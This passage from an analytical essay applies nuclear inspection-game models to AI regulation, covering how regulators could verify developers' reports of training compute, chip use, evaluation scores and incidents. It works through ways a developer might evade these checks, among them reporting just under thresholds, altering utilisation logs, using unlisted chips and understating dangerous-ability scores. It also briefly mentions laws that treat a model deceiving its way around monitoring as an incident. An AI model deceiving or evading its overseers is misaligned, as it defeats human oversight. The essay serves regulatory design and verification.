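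A safeguards authority should therefore not judge its system by how often its alarms prove justified, because alarms that are almost always justified could mean that the system deters falsification badly. The main difficulty is persuading officials to keep investigating alarms when past investigations have nearly always cleared the operator.

### An operator who has more to gain

The announced threshold of 9.99 kg just deters falsification if b = 1, and fails to if b is even slightly lower. Suppose the operator gains twice as much from falsification as the inspector assumed, so that b is 0.5. Falsification then has an expected payoff of about 0.25, while the expected payoff from honesty is close to zero. The operator will certainly falsify, with an even chance of being caught, and the inspector's payoff drops from −0.002 to −0.75.

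A threshold of 7.8 kg provides a safety margin because it deters falsification even when b is 0.5, and the additional false alarms reduce the inspector's payoff by only 0.004. If the inspector is sure that b is either 1 or 0.5, the lower threshold is worth choosing once the probability that b is 0.5 exceeds about half a per cent. The margin reduces the payoff more when measurements are less precise, because each reduction of the threshold then causes more false alarms.

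The inspector can choose much of its plan without knowing the payoffs. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example in which an inspector may make one surprise visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter of a year, and a stocktaking at the end of the year reveals any diversion. The operator gains d for each quarter that a diversion goes unnoticed and loses b on detection, so here b is not measured in units of the gain. The best plan against an operator who is certain to divert is to visit after the first quarter with probability 1/3, after the second with probability 1/2 and after the third with probability 1/6. The expected time to detection is then 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, whether the operator starts at the beginning of the first, second or third quarter.

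The operator is honest if b is more than 11/6 times d. The inspector can use the same three probabilities whether or not b exceeds this limit, because they make the operator's best diversion as unprofitable as possible. Avenhaus and Krieger call such a plan robust. If it doesn't deter the operator, no other timing of the single visit will. If the penalty is far enough above the limit, many other plans also deter. With b twice as large as d, the inspector could toss a coin to choose between the first and second quarters. Marc Kilgour called the set of all deterring plans the "cone of deterrence".

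Robustness is limited when false alarms are possible. The D-test is the best test of fully re-measured records whatever the payoffs, but the right α depends on b and h. Avenhaus and Krieger found robust plans for many of their games, but in some games only when the false-alarm probability is zero. Broadly, an inspector can use technical data alone to decide how to divide its effort, but it needs some idea of the operator's payoffs to decide how much effort is enough.

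### Detection goals in place of payoffs

The IAEA avoids estimating payoffs by fixing detection probabilities. Every such goal nevertheless implies a penalty. If checks produce no false alarms, the deterrence condition is β ≤ b/(1 + b), so a plan deters every operator for whom b is at least β/(1 − β). For the plutonium store, the agency's three common levels have these implications:

| Detection goal | Cans to check | Smallest penalty that deters |
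|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 | 4 times the gain |
| 0.5 | 32 | equal to the gain |
| 0.9 | 88 | one ninth of the gain |

For a single state, Avenhaus and Krieger regard a detection goal and a set of payoffs as equivalent, since each goal corresponds to some ratio b of loss to gain. The equivalence fails when one goal must cover several states with different incentives. Suppose two states have identical plutonium stores, but b is 4 in the first and 1/9 in the second. An inspector who knows these values can deter both states with 99 checks, 11 in the first and 88 in the second. A common goal of 0.5 takes 64 checks, including 21 unnecessary ones in the first state, and still doesn't deter the second. A common goal high enough to deter both takes 176 checks.

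According to Avenhaus and Krieger, IAEA administrators tried to use common values anyway and claimed to have good reasons. The American statistician Carl Bennett commented that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". To set different goals, the agency would have to estimate how tempted each member state is to build a bomb, and then defend the estimate to those same states. Equal treatment avoids this argument but results in too many checks in some places and too few in others. A detection goal also doesn't account for losses from false alarms, so with imperfect measurements it does not by itself determine the threshold.

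Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, ask how little effort is enough to deter two inspected parties at once. If each extra hour of inspection raises the detection probability by less than the one before, the inspector should divide its effort between the two parties in fixed shares. If each extra hour raises it by more, the inspector should choose one party at random and put all its effort there.

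Random checks of a store usually have diminishing returns. With two stores of 200 cans and b = 1 in both, 32 checks in each, or 64 in total, are enough to give each operator an even chance of being caught. An inspector who picked one store by coin toss would need 197 checks there, because detection in the chosen store would have to be certain to give each operator the same chance.

The opposite happens when small efforts achieve almost nothing. Suppose the detection probability is the square of the effort, so that an effort of 1 makes detection certain. If the inspector visits both sites, it needs an effort of 0.71 at each, or 1.41 in total, to give each operator a detection probability of 0.5. If it tosses a coin to choose which site to visit, it needs a total effort of only 1. Here, too, the inspector should announce the coin toss but not its result. Avenhaus and Kilgour conclude that fixing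 the division of effort in advance can be very wasteful, which counts against rules that assign every facility the same number of inspection days.

### When falsifying itself is costly

So far, false figures have cost the operator nothing unless the inspector raised an alarm. In some settings falsification itself has a cost, and an inspector can use this when designing a test. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) takes as its main example car emissions, where manufacturers have installed devices that reduce emissions only during tests. In the model, a regulator publishes a test, the manufacturer may secretly falsify its inputs, and the cost rises with the size of the falsification.

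Suppose the legal limit is 100 g, cars emit between 80 and 120 g, and each gram of falsification costs the manufacturer 5 per cent of what approval is worth. If the pass mark is 100 g, the maker of a car that emits 110 g will falsify by 10 g and pass. The regulator should instead set the pass mark at 80 g. The maker of a car that emits 95 g then falsifies by 15 g, at a cost of 75 per cent of the value of approval, and passes. The maker of a car that emits 101 g does not falsify, because the 21 g needed would cost more than approval is worth. The cars within the legal limit pass and the others fail, although most of the passing results are false. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best tests must induce it.

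If falsification costs only 4 per cent of the value of approval per gram, a pass mark of 80 g no longer deters everyone, because the maker of the 101 g car could reach it for 84 per cent of that value. The regulator therefore approves such a car with probability 0.16 when its maker does not falsify the result, so the maker gains nothing by falsifying. If falsification costs even less, the regulator also has to reject some cars that meet the limit.

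Credibility is less of a problem for this regulator than for the inspector of the drum store. The regulator must commit to the test, but once it has the result, it wants to approve the cars that passed, because on average they deserve it. The inspector must promise to raise an alarm even though it will not want to when the time comes.

A nuclear operator loses almost nothing by leaving an old figure in a record. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that a test of the submitted figures alone then provides no useful information. The test is useful only if the inspector can also observe how much the operator has falsified. In that case, the best tests have more possible results than pass and fail, and a good result counts for less the more falsification the inspector observes.

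## What do these models imply for quantities that AI developers report about themselves?

Companies that train the largest AI models now have to report on their own work, and like nuclear operators, they hold most of the evidence that could contradict their reports. In an inspection game, the developer is the operator, and a regulator or auditor is the inspector. The reported quantities include the computing power used for training, the number and use of specialised chips, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

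### What developers must report

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can serve many tasks, must document the model's training compute and give the documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

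Three American states have passed similar laws. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) came first and already applies. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

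| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Duty to report training compute | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Commission may evaluate the model | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

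In the three states, whether the law covers a model depends on its total training compute, including later fine-tuning. Developers do not have to publish that total. The information they must publish for each new model includes its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

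A developer that exceeds 10²⁶ operations and doesn't report it has not falsified a compute record, because there is no such record. The regulator has no reported figure to compare with its own estimate, so it first has to find out which companies should have reported. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement that lists their owners, addresses and contacts, and any other information the responsible office asks for. The office might be able to ask for training compute in that statement.

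*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. California has since set up a voluntary system in which independent verification organisations assess AI models, according to the California State Senate, and CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors. A voluntary system will tend to attract developers that expect to pass, so it does little to check those with something to hide.

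### Records, measurements and payoffs

The terms of the inspection game carry over as follows:

| | Training compute | Chip inventory | Evaluation results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | Operations reported for one training run | One listed chip and its declared use | Reported score on one test |
| M | Operations left out of the report | Chips needed for a hidden training run | Amount by which the scores understate a dangerous ability |
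| σ | Error in the inspector's estimate | None in counting chips, but some in recognising misuse | Chance variation and differences in how the test was run |
| k | Training runs the inspector re-estimates | Chips the inspector checks | Tests the inspector repeats |

The penalty b covers fines, lost contracts and any forced withdrawal of the model. The loss from a false alarm, h, includes the cost of answering the accusation and perhaps a delayed release. As before, both are measured relative to the developer's gain from undetected falsification.

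A nuclear operator that falsifies its records overstates what is in the store, but an AI developer usually wants to understate how much compute it used or how well its model performs a dangerous task. An inspector checking a developer therefore raises an alarm when the reported value is too far below the inspector's own.

An inspector can check a reported evaluation score by repeating some of the tasks under the same conditions. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks in a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, but the developer reports 40 per cent. With a false-alarm probability α of 0.05, the inspector detects the false score with probability 0.42 by repeating 50 tasks and 0.89 by repeating 200. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that the model's true success rate is 40 per cent if the developer is honest.

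Testing a model on more tasks reduces only the chance variation in its score. The score can also depend on the instructions, tools and time the model receives, so a developer that tests with poor tools can truthfully report a low score that understates what the model can do. An inspector who repeats the test exactly will find no discrepancy, and so has to check how the developer ran the test as well as what it reported.

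The state laws call for summaries of these assessments, and developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. The Illinois General Assembly requires the summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". That makes reports easier to compare, but nobody can re-measure the results in a summary without access to the model.

### Would the fine deter a false report?

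Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by falsifying a report, for example by avoiding a delay to a new model, and would lose that gain and pay a fine of $0.6 billion if the regulator detected the falsification. Then b is 0.6. Leaving false alarms aside, the deterrence condition β ≤ b/(1 + b) requires

1 − β ≥ 1/1.6 = 0.625

so the regulator has to detect at least 62.5 per cent of such falsifications.

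The European Commission could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion at most $0.6 billion, which is 3 per cent of that turnover. The Commission's *Article 101*, an online text of the provision on fines, lists supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" among the grounds. This wording appears next to the Commission's power to request documents and information, so it clearly covers a false answer to a request. A false figure in a notification that nobody requested probably falls under another ground in the same article, infringement of the Act's provisions. In every case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

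The article also allows the same maximum fine for refusing to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation. If the fine for refusing an inspection were lower than the fine for being caught, a developer with something to hide would refuse.

Because the European fine rises with a company's turnover, b depends on the gain as a share of turnover. A gain of 5 per cent of turnover gives the b of 0.6 in the example. A gain of 1 per cent gives a b of 3, so a detection probability of 0.25 is enough to deter falsification.

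American state fines have a fixed ceiling, so b falls as the stakes rise. Here are the detection probabilities needed to deter a developer that would gain $1 billion:

| Fine | b | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| $200 million | 0.2 | 0.833 |
| $10 million | 0.01 | 0.990 |
| $3 million | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| $1 million | 0.001 | 0.999 |

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the state's bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The cut makes little difference for a gain this large, since even the original penalty would have required near-certain detection for deterrence. For a gain of $1 million, however, it raises the required probability of detection from 0.09 to 0.5.

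The fine is only part of the penalty, and for a well-known company it may be the smaller part. Customers may leave, investors may sue and governments may cancel contracts. If these losses came to $599 million, a $1 million fine would bring b to 0.6. But the losses are much harder to estimate than a legal maximum fine, and they depend on whether the public learns of the falsification.

The largest weakness in the example is the assumption that the developer loses the whole gain when the regulator detects the falsification. A diverted can of plutonium can in principle go back to the store. A developer that has had a model on the market for a year has already received the revenue, and perhaps a lead over its competitors as well. If it keeps a share s of the gain, the required detection probability becomes

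1 − β ≥ 1/(1.6 − s)

With s at 0.3, the regulator has to detect 77 per cent of falsifications to deter the developer, and with s at 0.5, 91 per cent. Once the developer keeps more than 60 per cent of the gain, the fine is smaller than what it keeps, so even certain detection doesn't deter it. Early detection is worth more here than in the simple model because it reduces both the harm and the gain that the developer keeps.

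The fine may also be well below the maximum. The European Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, and the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it. In the American states, a false statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An alarm therefore leads to a penalty only if the regulator can also prove its case. If an inspection finds 95 per cent of falsifications and the regulator wins 60 per cent of the cases, the probability of a penalty is 0.57, below the 0.625 needed in the example.

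New York and Illinois ban every developer of a frontier model from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the clauses that impose fines of up to $3 million apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million. The bans concern catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, so it is uncertain whether a false statement about training compute alone would violate them.

### Checking one reported total

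A developer trains a model with 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations and reports 0.95 × 10²⁵, just below the European threshold. The inspector makes an independent estimate with an error of about 30 per cent. Such an estimate multiplies several uncertain quantities, namely the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran, so it makes sense to treat the errors as proportional. Let the logarithm of the estimate be normally distributed around the logarithm of the true value, with a standard deviation s of 0.3. The detection probability is

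1 − β = Φ(ln(true/reported)/s − U(1 − α))

With α = 0.05, this gives

Φ(0.314/0.3 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.60) = 0.27

The inspector raises an alarm only if the estimate exceeds 1.56 × 10²⁵, well above what the developer actually used. Because there is only one record, the inspector can't reduce the error by adding up many differences. No choice of test will help either, so the inspector needs a more precise estimate.

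The next table combines this with the earlier example. The third column gives the loss on detection that would deter a developer with $1 billion to gain, if it also forfeits that gain when caught. The last column gives the turnover at which the European maximum equals that loss.

| Error in the estimate | Detection probability | Fine needed | Turnover needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.27 | $2.6 billion | $88 billion |
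| 20% | 0.47 | $1.1 billion | $38 billion |
| 16% | 0.62 | $0.6 billion | $20 billion |
| 10% | 0.93 | $0.07 billion | $2.4 billion |

Reducing the measurement error from 20 to 10 per cent cuts the necessary fine by a factor of about 15. For a regulator that can't change the law, improving measurements is more promising than seeking higher fines.

A higher α also helps. At 0.23, the inspector with the 30 per cent error would reach a detection probability of 0.625, but would question almost one honest developer in four. That rate would be intolerable in nuclear safeguards, but it may be acceptable here if an alarm leads only to a confidential request for documents, which is a small burden on an honest company. Public accusations at that rate would soon discredit the regulator.

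#### Is the estimate really independent?

All these figures assume that the developer's falsification does not affect the inspector's estimate. Suppose the inspector counts the chips and knows how long the training ran, but takes the chips' utilisation (the share of their maximum speed that the training used) from the developer's logs. If the true utilisation is 40 per cent and the developer changes the logs to show 29 per cent, the inspector's estimate falls from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to about 0.95 × 10²⁵. The estimate then matches the report, and the detection probability drops to 0.05, the same as the false-alarm probability.

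A developer can mislead an inspector by falsifying a single quantity if the inspector has no other source for it. Electricity meters, an outside data centre's records or a rerun of part of the training could provide a check, as long as the developer doesn't control them. Which quantities the inspector measures independently matters more than how many logs the inspector reads.

An inspector who uses the same utilisation figure for many training runs makes the same error in each, so adding runs does not make the total more reliable. Similarly, weighing more drums on one scale did not remove the scale's error.

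#### Reporting just below the threshold

In the nuclear game, M is fixed because any smaller amount is useless to the operator. A legal threshold works differently. A developer that has used slightly more than 10²⁵ operations needs only a slightly false report to avoid the extra duties, and it gets the full benefit. If developers report just below 10²⁵ and the inspector's error is 30 per cent, the detection probabilities at α = 0.05 are:

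| True compute | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 0.07 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.22 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.75 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 0.98 |

A developer that falsifies its figure runs the least risk by reporting one just low enough to avoid the duties. In the main example, the developer could lower its risk from 0.27 to 0.22 by reporting a figure just below 10²⁵ instead of 0.95 × 10²⁵.

The top row may not be a serious safety problem, because a model trained with 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations is probably no more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁵. Missing the model trained with three times the threshold number of operations would be worse, but the inspector is very likely to find it.

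A cluster of reports just under the threshold does not prove that anyone is lying, because an honest developer can plan a training run to stop at 0.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP to avoid the paperwork. A developer that exceeded the threshold could falsely report the same figure, and only measuring the compute used can tell the two apart.

The inspector can make falsification harder by lowering the reported figure that triggers a closer check. Suppose every developer that reports more than 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations has to open its records, and that this reveals the true figure. To avoid this, the developer with 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations has to report no more than 0.5 × 10²⁵, and the same rough estimate detects that false report with probability 0.94. The drawback is that honest developers between 0.5 and 1.0 × 10²⁵ also have to open their records, although they are within the limit. The stricter pass mark in the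 car emissions example works on a related principle.

A developer and an inspector can also honestly reach different figures if they interpret the definition differently. In the American laws, the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications of an earlier model. A developer may argue that some experiments or preparatory work don't belong in the total. If a dispute over what counts could change the result by 30 per cent, a more accurate count of operations would not settle whether the report was false.

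### Sampling chips

Now suppose the inspector has a complete list of 10,000 chips, of which the developer is using 100 for an undeclared purpose. The inspector checks 300 at random and always recognises misuse. The probability of missing all 100 is approximately

(1 − 300/10,000)¹⁰⁰ = 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048

so the detection probability is about 0.95.

The example is quite demanding, because 100 chips can't do much by the standard of these laws. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 100 of them would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁵ operations. A developer that wants to finish in 90 days needs about 3,200 chips, and eight random checks among the 10,000 are enough for a detection probability of 0.95. If the developer can wait a year, it needs only about 800 chips, and the inspector needs 37 checks.

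The number of misused chips therefore depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. The inspector has to choose the longest hidden run worth worrying about, much as a nuclear inspector has to choose a value for M. A long run also has a drawback for the developer, because the model may be out of date by the time it is ready.

Random checks also work in a very large fleet. If 3,200 of 100,000 chips are training a hidden model, 93 random checks will detect it with probability 0.95. Comparing the fleet's total chip-hours with all the declared uses is much less effective, because the hidden run takes up only 3.2 per cent of the fleet's time. If the declared uses are uncertain by 5 per cent, the comparison will detect the run with probability 0.16 at a false-alarm rate of 0.05.

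#### What does an inspector see on a chip?

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the inspector recognises misuse. Plutonium taken from a can is still missing when the inspector arrives, but a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that didn't. A developer that knows an inspector is coming can also stop a hidden training run and replace the program with a permitted one.

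*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a technical answer in which software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would also keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how training produced the snapshots. Inspectors could then examine the snapshots on a random sample of chips, even long after the run had ended. The proposal also includes monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked chips.

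This is close to attributes sampling. The inspector assumes that a forbidden run needs a certain amount of chip time and works out how many chips to examine. The calculation gives the probability of detection, but a game would also have to include the developer's gains and losses and its choice of whether to cheat.

If inspectors recognise only some of the misuse, they need larger samples. In the first example, an inspector with a 50 per cent chance of recognising a misused chip would detect the misuse with probability 0.78 after 300 checks, instead of 0.95, and would need about 590 checks to reach 0.95. This holds only if each misused chip escapes recognition independently of the others. If one trick deceives the inspector on every chip, a larger sample hardly helps.

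Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, seek protection from having several methods at once. They describe six largely independent approaches, which rely on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. If each approach had a detection probability of 0.3 and they were fully independent, at least one would succeed with probability

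1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88

If a single weakness defeated all six layers, the probability would stay at 0.3. The value of adding layers therefore depends on which weaknesses they share. For instance, an incomplete list of data centres would make all the devices on listed chips equally useless.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also study international agreements, in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Like Baker and colleagues, they mainly ask what states could verify and how. Neither work solves an inspection game by deriving a cheating plan and an inspection plan that are best replies to each other. Such a game needs the probability of detecting a given kind of cheating, but that probability alone is not enough to solve it, because the developer's best reply may be a different kind of cheating.

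#### Chips that are not on the list

If 50 of the 100 misused chips are missing from the inspector's list, the detection probability falls from 0.95 to 0.78. If all 100 are missing, the probability is zero, no matter how many listed chips the inspector checks. A developer that knows this will put the whole hidden run on unlisted chips.

An inspector could try to close the gap with a balance like the one for nuclear material:

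missing chips = opening stock + chips received − chips disposed of − closing stock

Chips are easier to verify because they are whole objects. If the records are true, a correct count will match them exactly, so even one missing chip needs an explanation.

But the developer supplies the figure for chips received, so it can leave a delivery out of both the receipts and the closing stock, and the account will still balance. To detect this, the inspector needs the manufacturer's sales records, which only help if resellers and later buyers report as well. A developer can also rent computing power from another company, so a list of the chips it owns may not include all the chips it can use.

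### Incidents, employees and auditors

An unreported incident poses a similar problem, because the inspector can't draw it from a list of reported ones. Suppose the company has an internal file of 2,000 problems, of which five should have gone to the regulator but didn't. An inspector who reads 200 at random finds at least one of the five with probability 0.41, but that probability falls to zero if nobody wrote the five down.

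The reporting deadlines might discourage a developer from investigating possible incidents. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and in California, the 15 days begin when it discovers the incident. A developer that doesn't investigate a strange result may never reach either point. The model of false records doesn't include this choice, since an operator always knows whether it has removed material.

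The state laws also count a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring as an incident, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer's logs may then be wrong even though no employee has falsified them. In that case the inspector and the developer both want to find the error, which makes this a different game from the one in the previous sections.

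Employees may be the best source for events that left no record. If 20 people know about an unreported incident and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of telling the regulator, at least one will do so with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

which is slightly more than the 0.625 needed in the $1 billion example. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same threat of dismissal can silence everyone. A law that protects employees acts on all 20 at once for the same reason. Raising each person's chance to 10 per cent would bring the total to 0.88.

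The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Protected employees may also use the attorney general's hotline. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this stronger than California's approach and notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly audit of whether a large developer has followed the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The audit doesn't directly test whether incident reports are complete, because the rules on reporting incidents are in a separate section of the law. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to review them at its premises and may restrict note-taking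 and copying.

Such restrictions protect trade secrets, but they can weaken a random sample. If the developer learns which files the auditor has chosen before handing them over, it may be able to correct those files first. The operator of a reprocessing plant had a similar advantage when it could see which batches the inspector measured. The developer could remove this doubt by giving the auditor a cryptographic hash of every file in advance. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The auditor could then draw the sample without seeing any of the contents beforehand. A matching hash shows only that nobody changed the file after the hash was made, so the developer has to deliver the hashes before it knows what would look suspicious.

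The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bans financial interests between the two and any payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. In the unannounced game, the inspector of the drum store raised an alarm once the probability of falsification exceeded e/(1 + e − a), or 0.17. If the fear of losing a client raises e from 0.1 to 0.8 and a stays at 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.62, and the auditor would stay silent about some reports that were more likely false than true.

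### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The comparison with nuclear inspections is most convincing for chips, because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, and a large training run occupies thousands of them for months. An inspector can draw a random sample and calculate what it guarantees without trusting the developer. Computer records also have an advantage over nuclear records, because an inspector can repeat a small part of the training and compare the results if the developer has kept the data and the program. This is difficult to do with a chemical process that has already taken place.

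The payoffs may also be easier to estimate than in nuclear safeguards, where researchers could not agree on what a bomb is worth to a state. A company's fines are in dollars, as are at least some of its gains from releasing a model sooner. A regulator could use these figures to judge whether a penalty is too small by a factor of two or a thousand, even if it can't calculate the best alarm threshold.

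Material accountancy, however, depends on plutonium being missing from a store after someone takes it. When a developer uses a chip for a forbidden run, nothing is missing afterwards. The resulting model is a file that someone can copy without reducing the original, so no similar balance exists for model weights.

The harmful quantity is also much less certain for training compute than for plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a rough figure, but it is based on the physics of a nuclear explosive. The thresholds for training compute differ by a factor of ten between the EU and the American states. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models may fall below a fixed threshold. An inspector who detects every false report about the 10²⁵ threshold has enforced the rule, but may still have missed a dangerous model that needed only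 half as many operations.

Safeguards authorities also have decades of paired measurements from which to estimate σ, whereas the 30 per cent error in the compute example is only an assumption. To set a defensible α, a regulator would first need to compare its estimates with the true totals for many training runs, preferably at companies that gain nothing by misleading it.

Undeclared sites are a weakness of both nuclear and AI inspections. Sampling one nuclear store gives an inspector no information about a second store they have never heard of. For AI, there is still no list of places to inspect. A regulator with a limited budget may therefore gain more from tracing chip sales and rented computing power than from checking an extra hundred chips at a data centre the developer has already declared.
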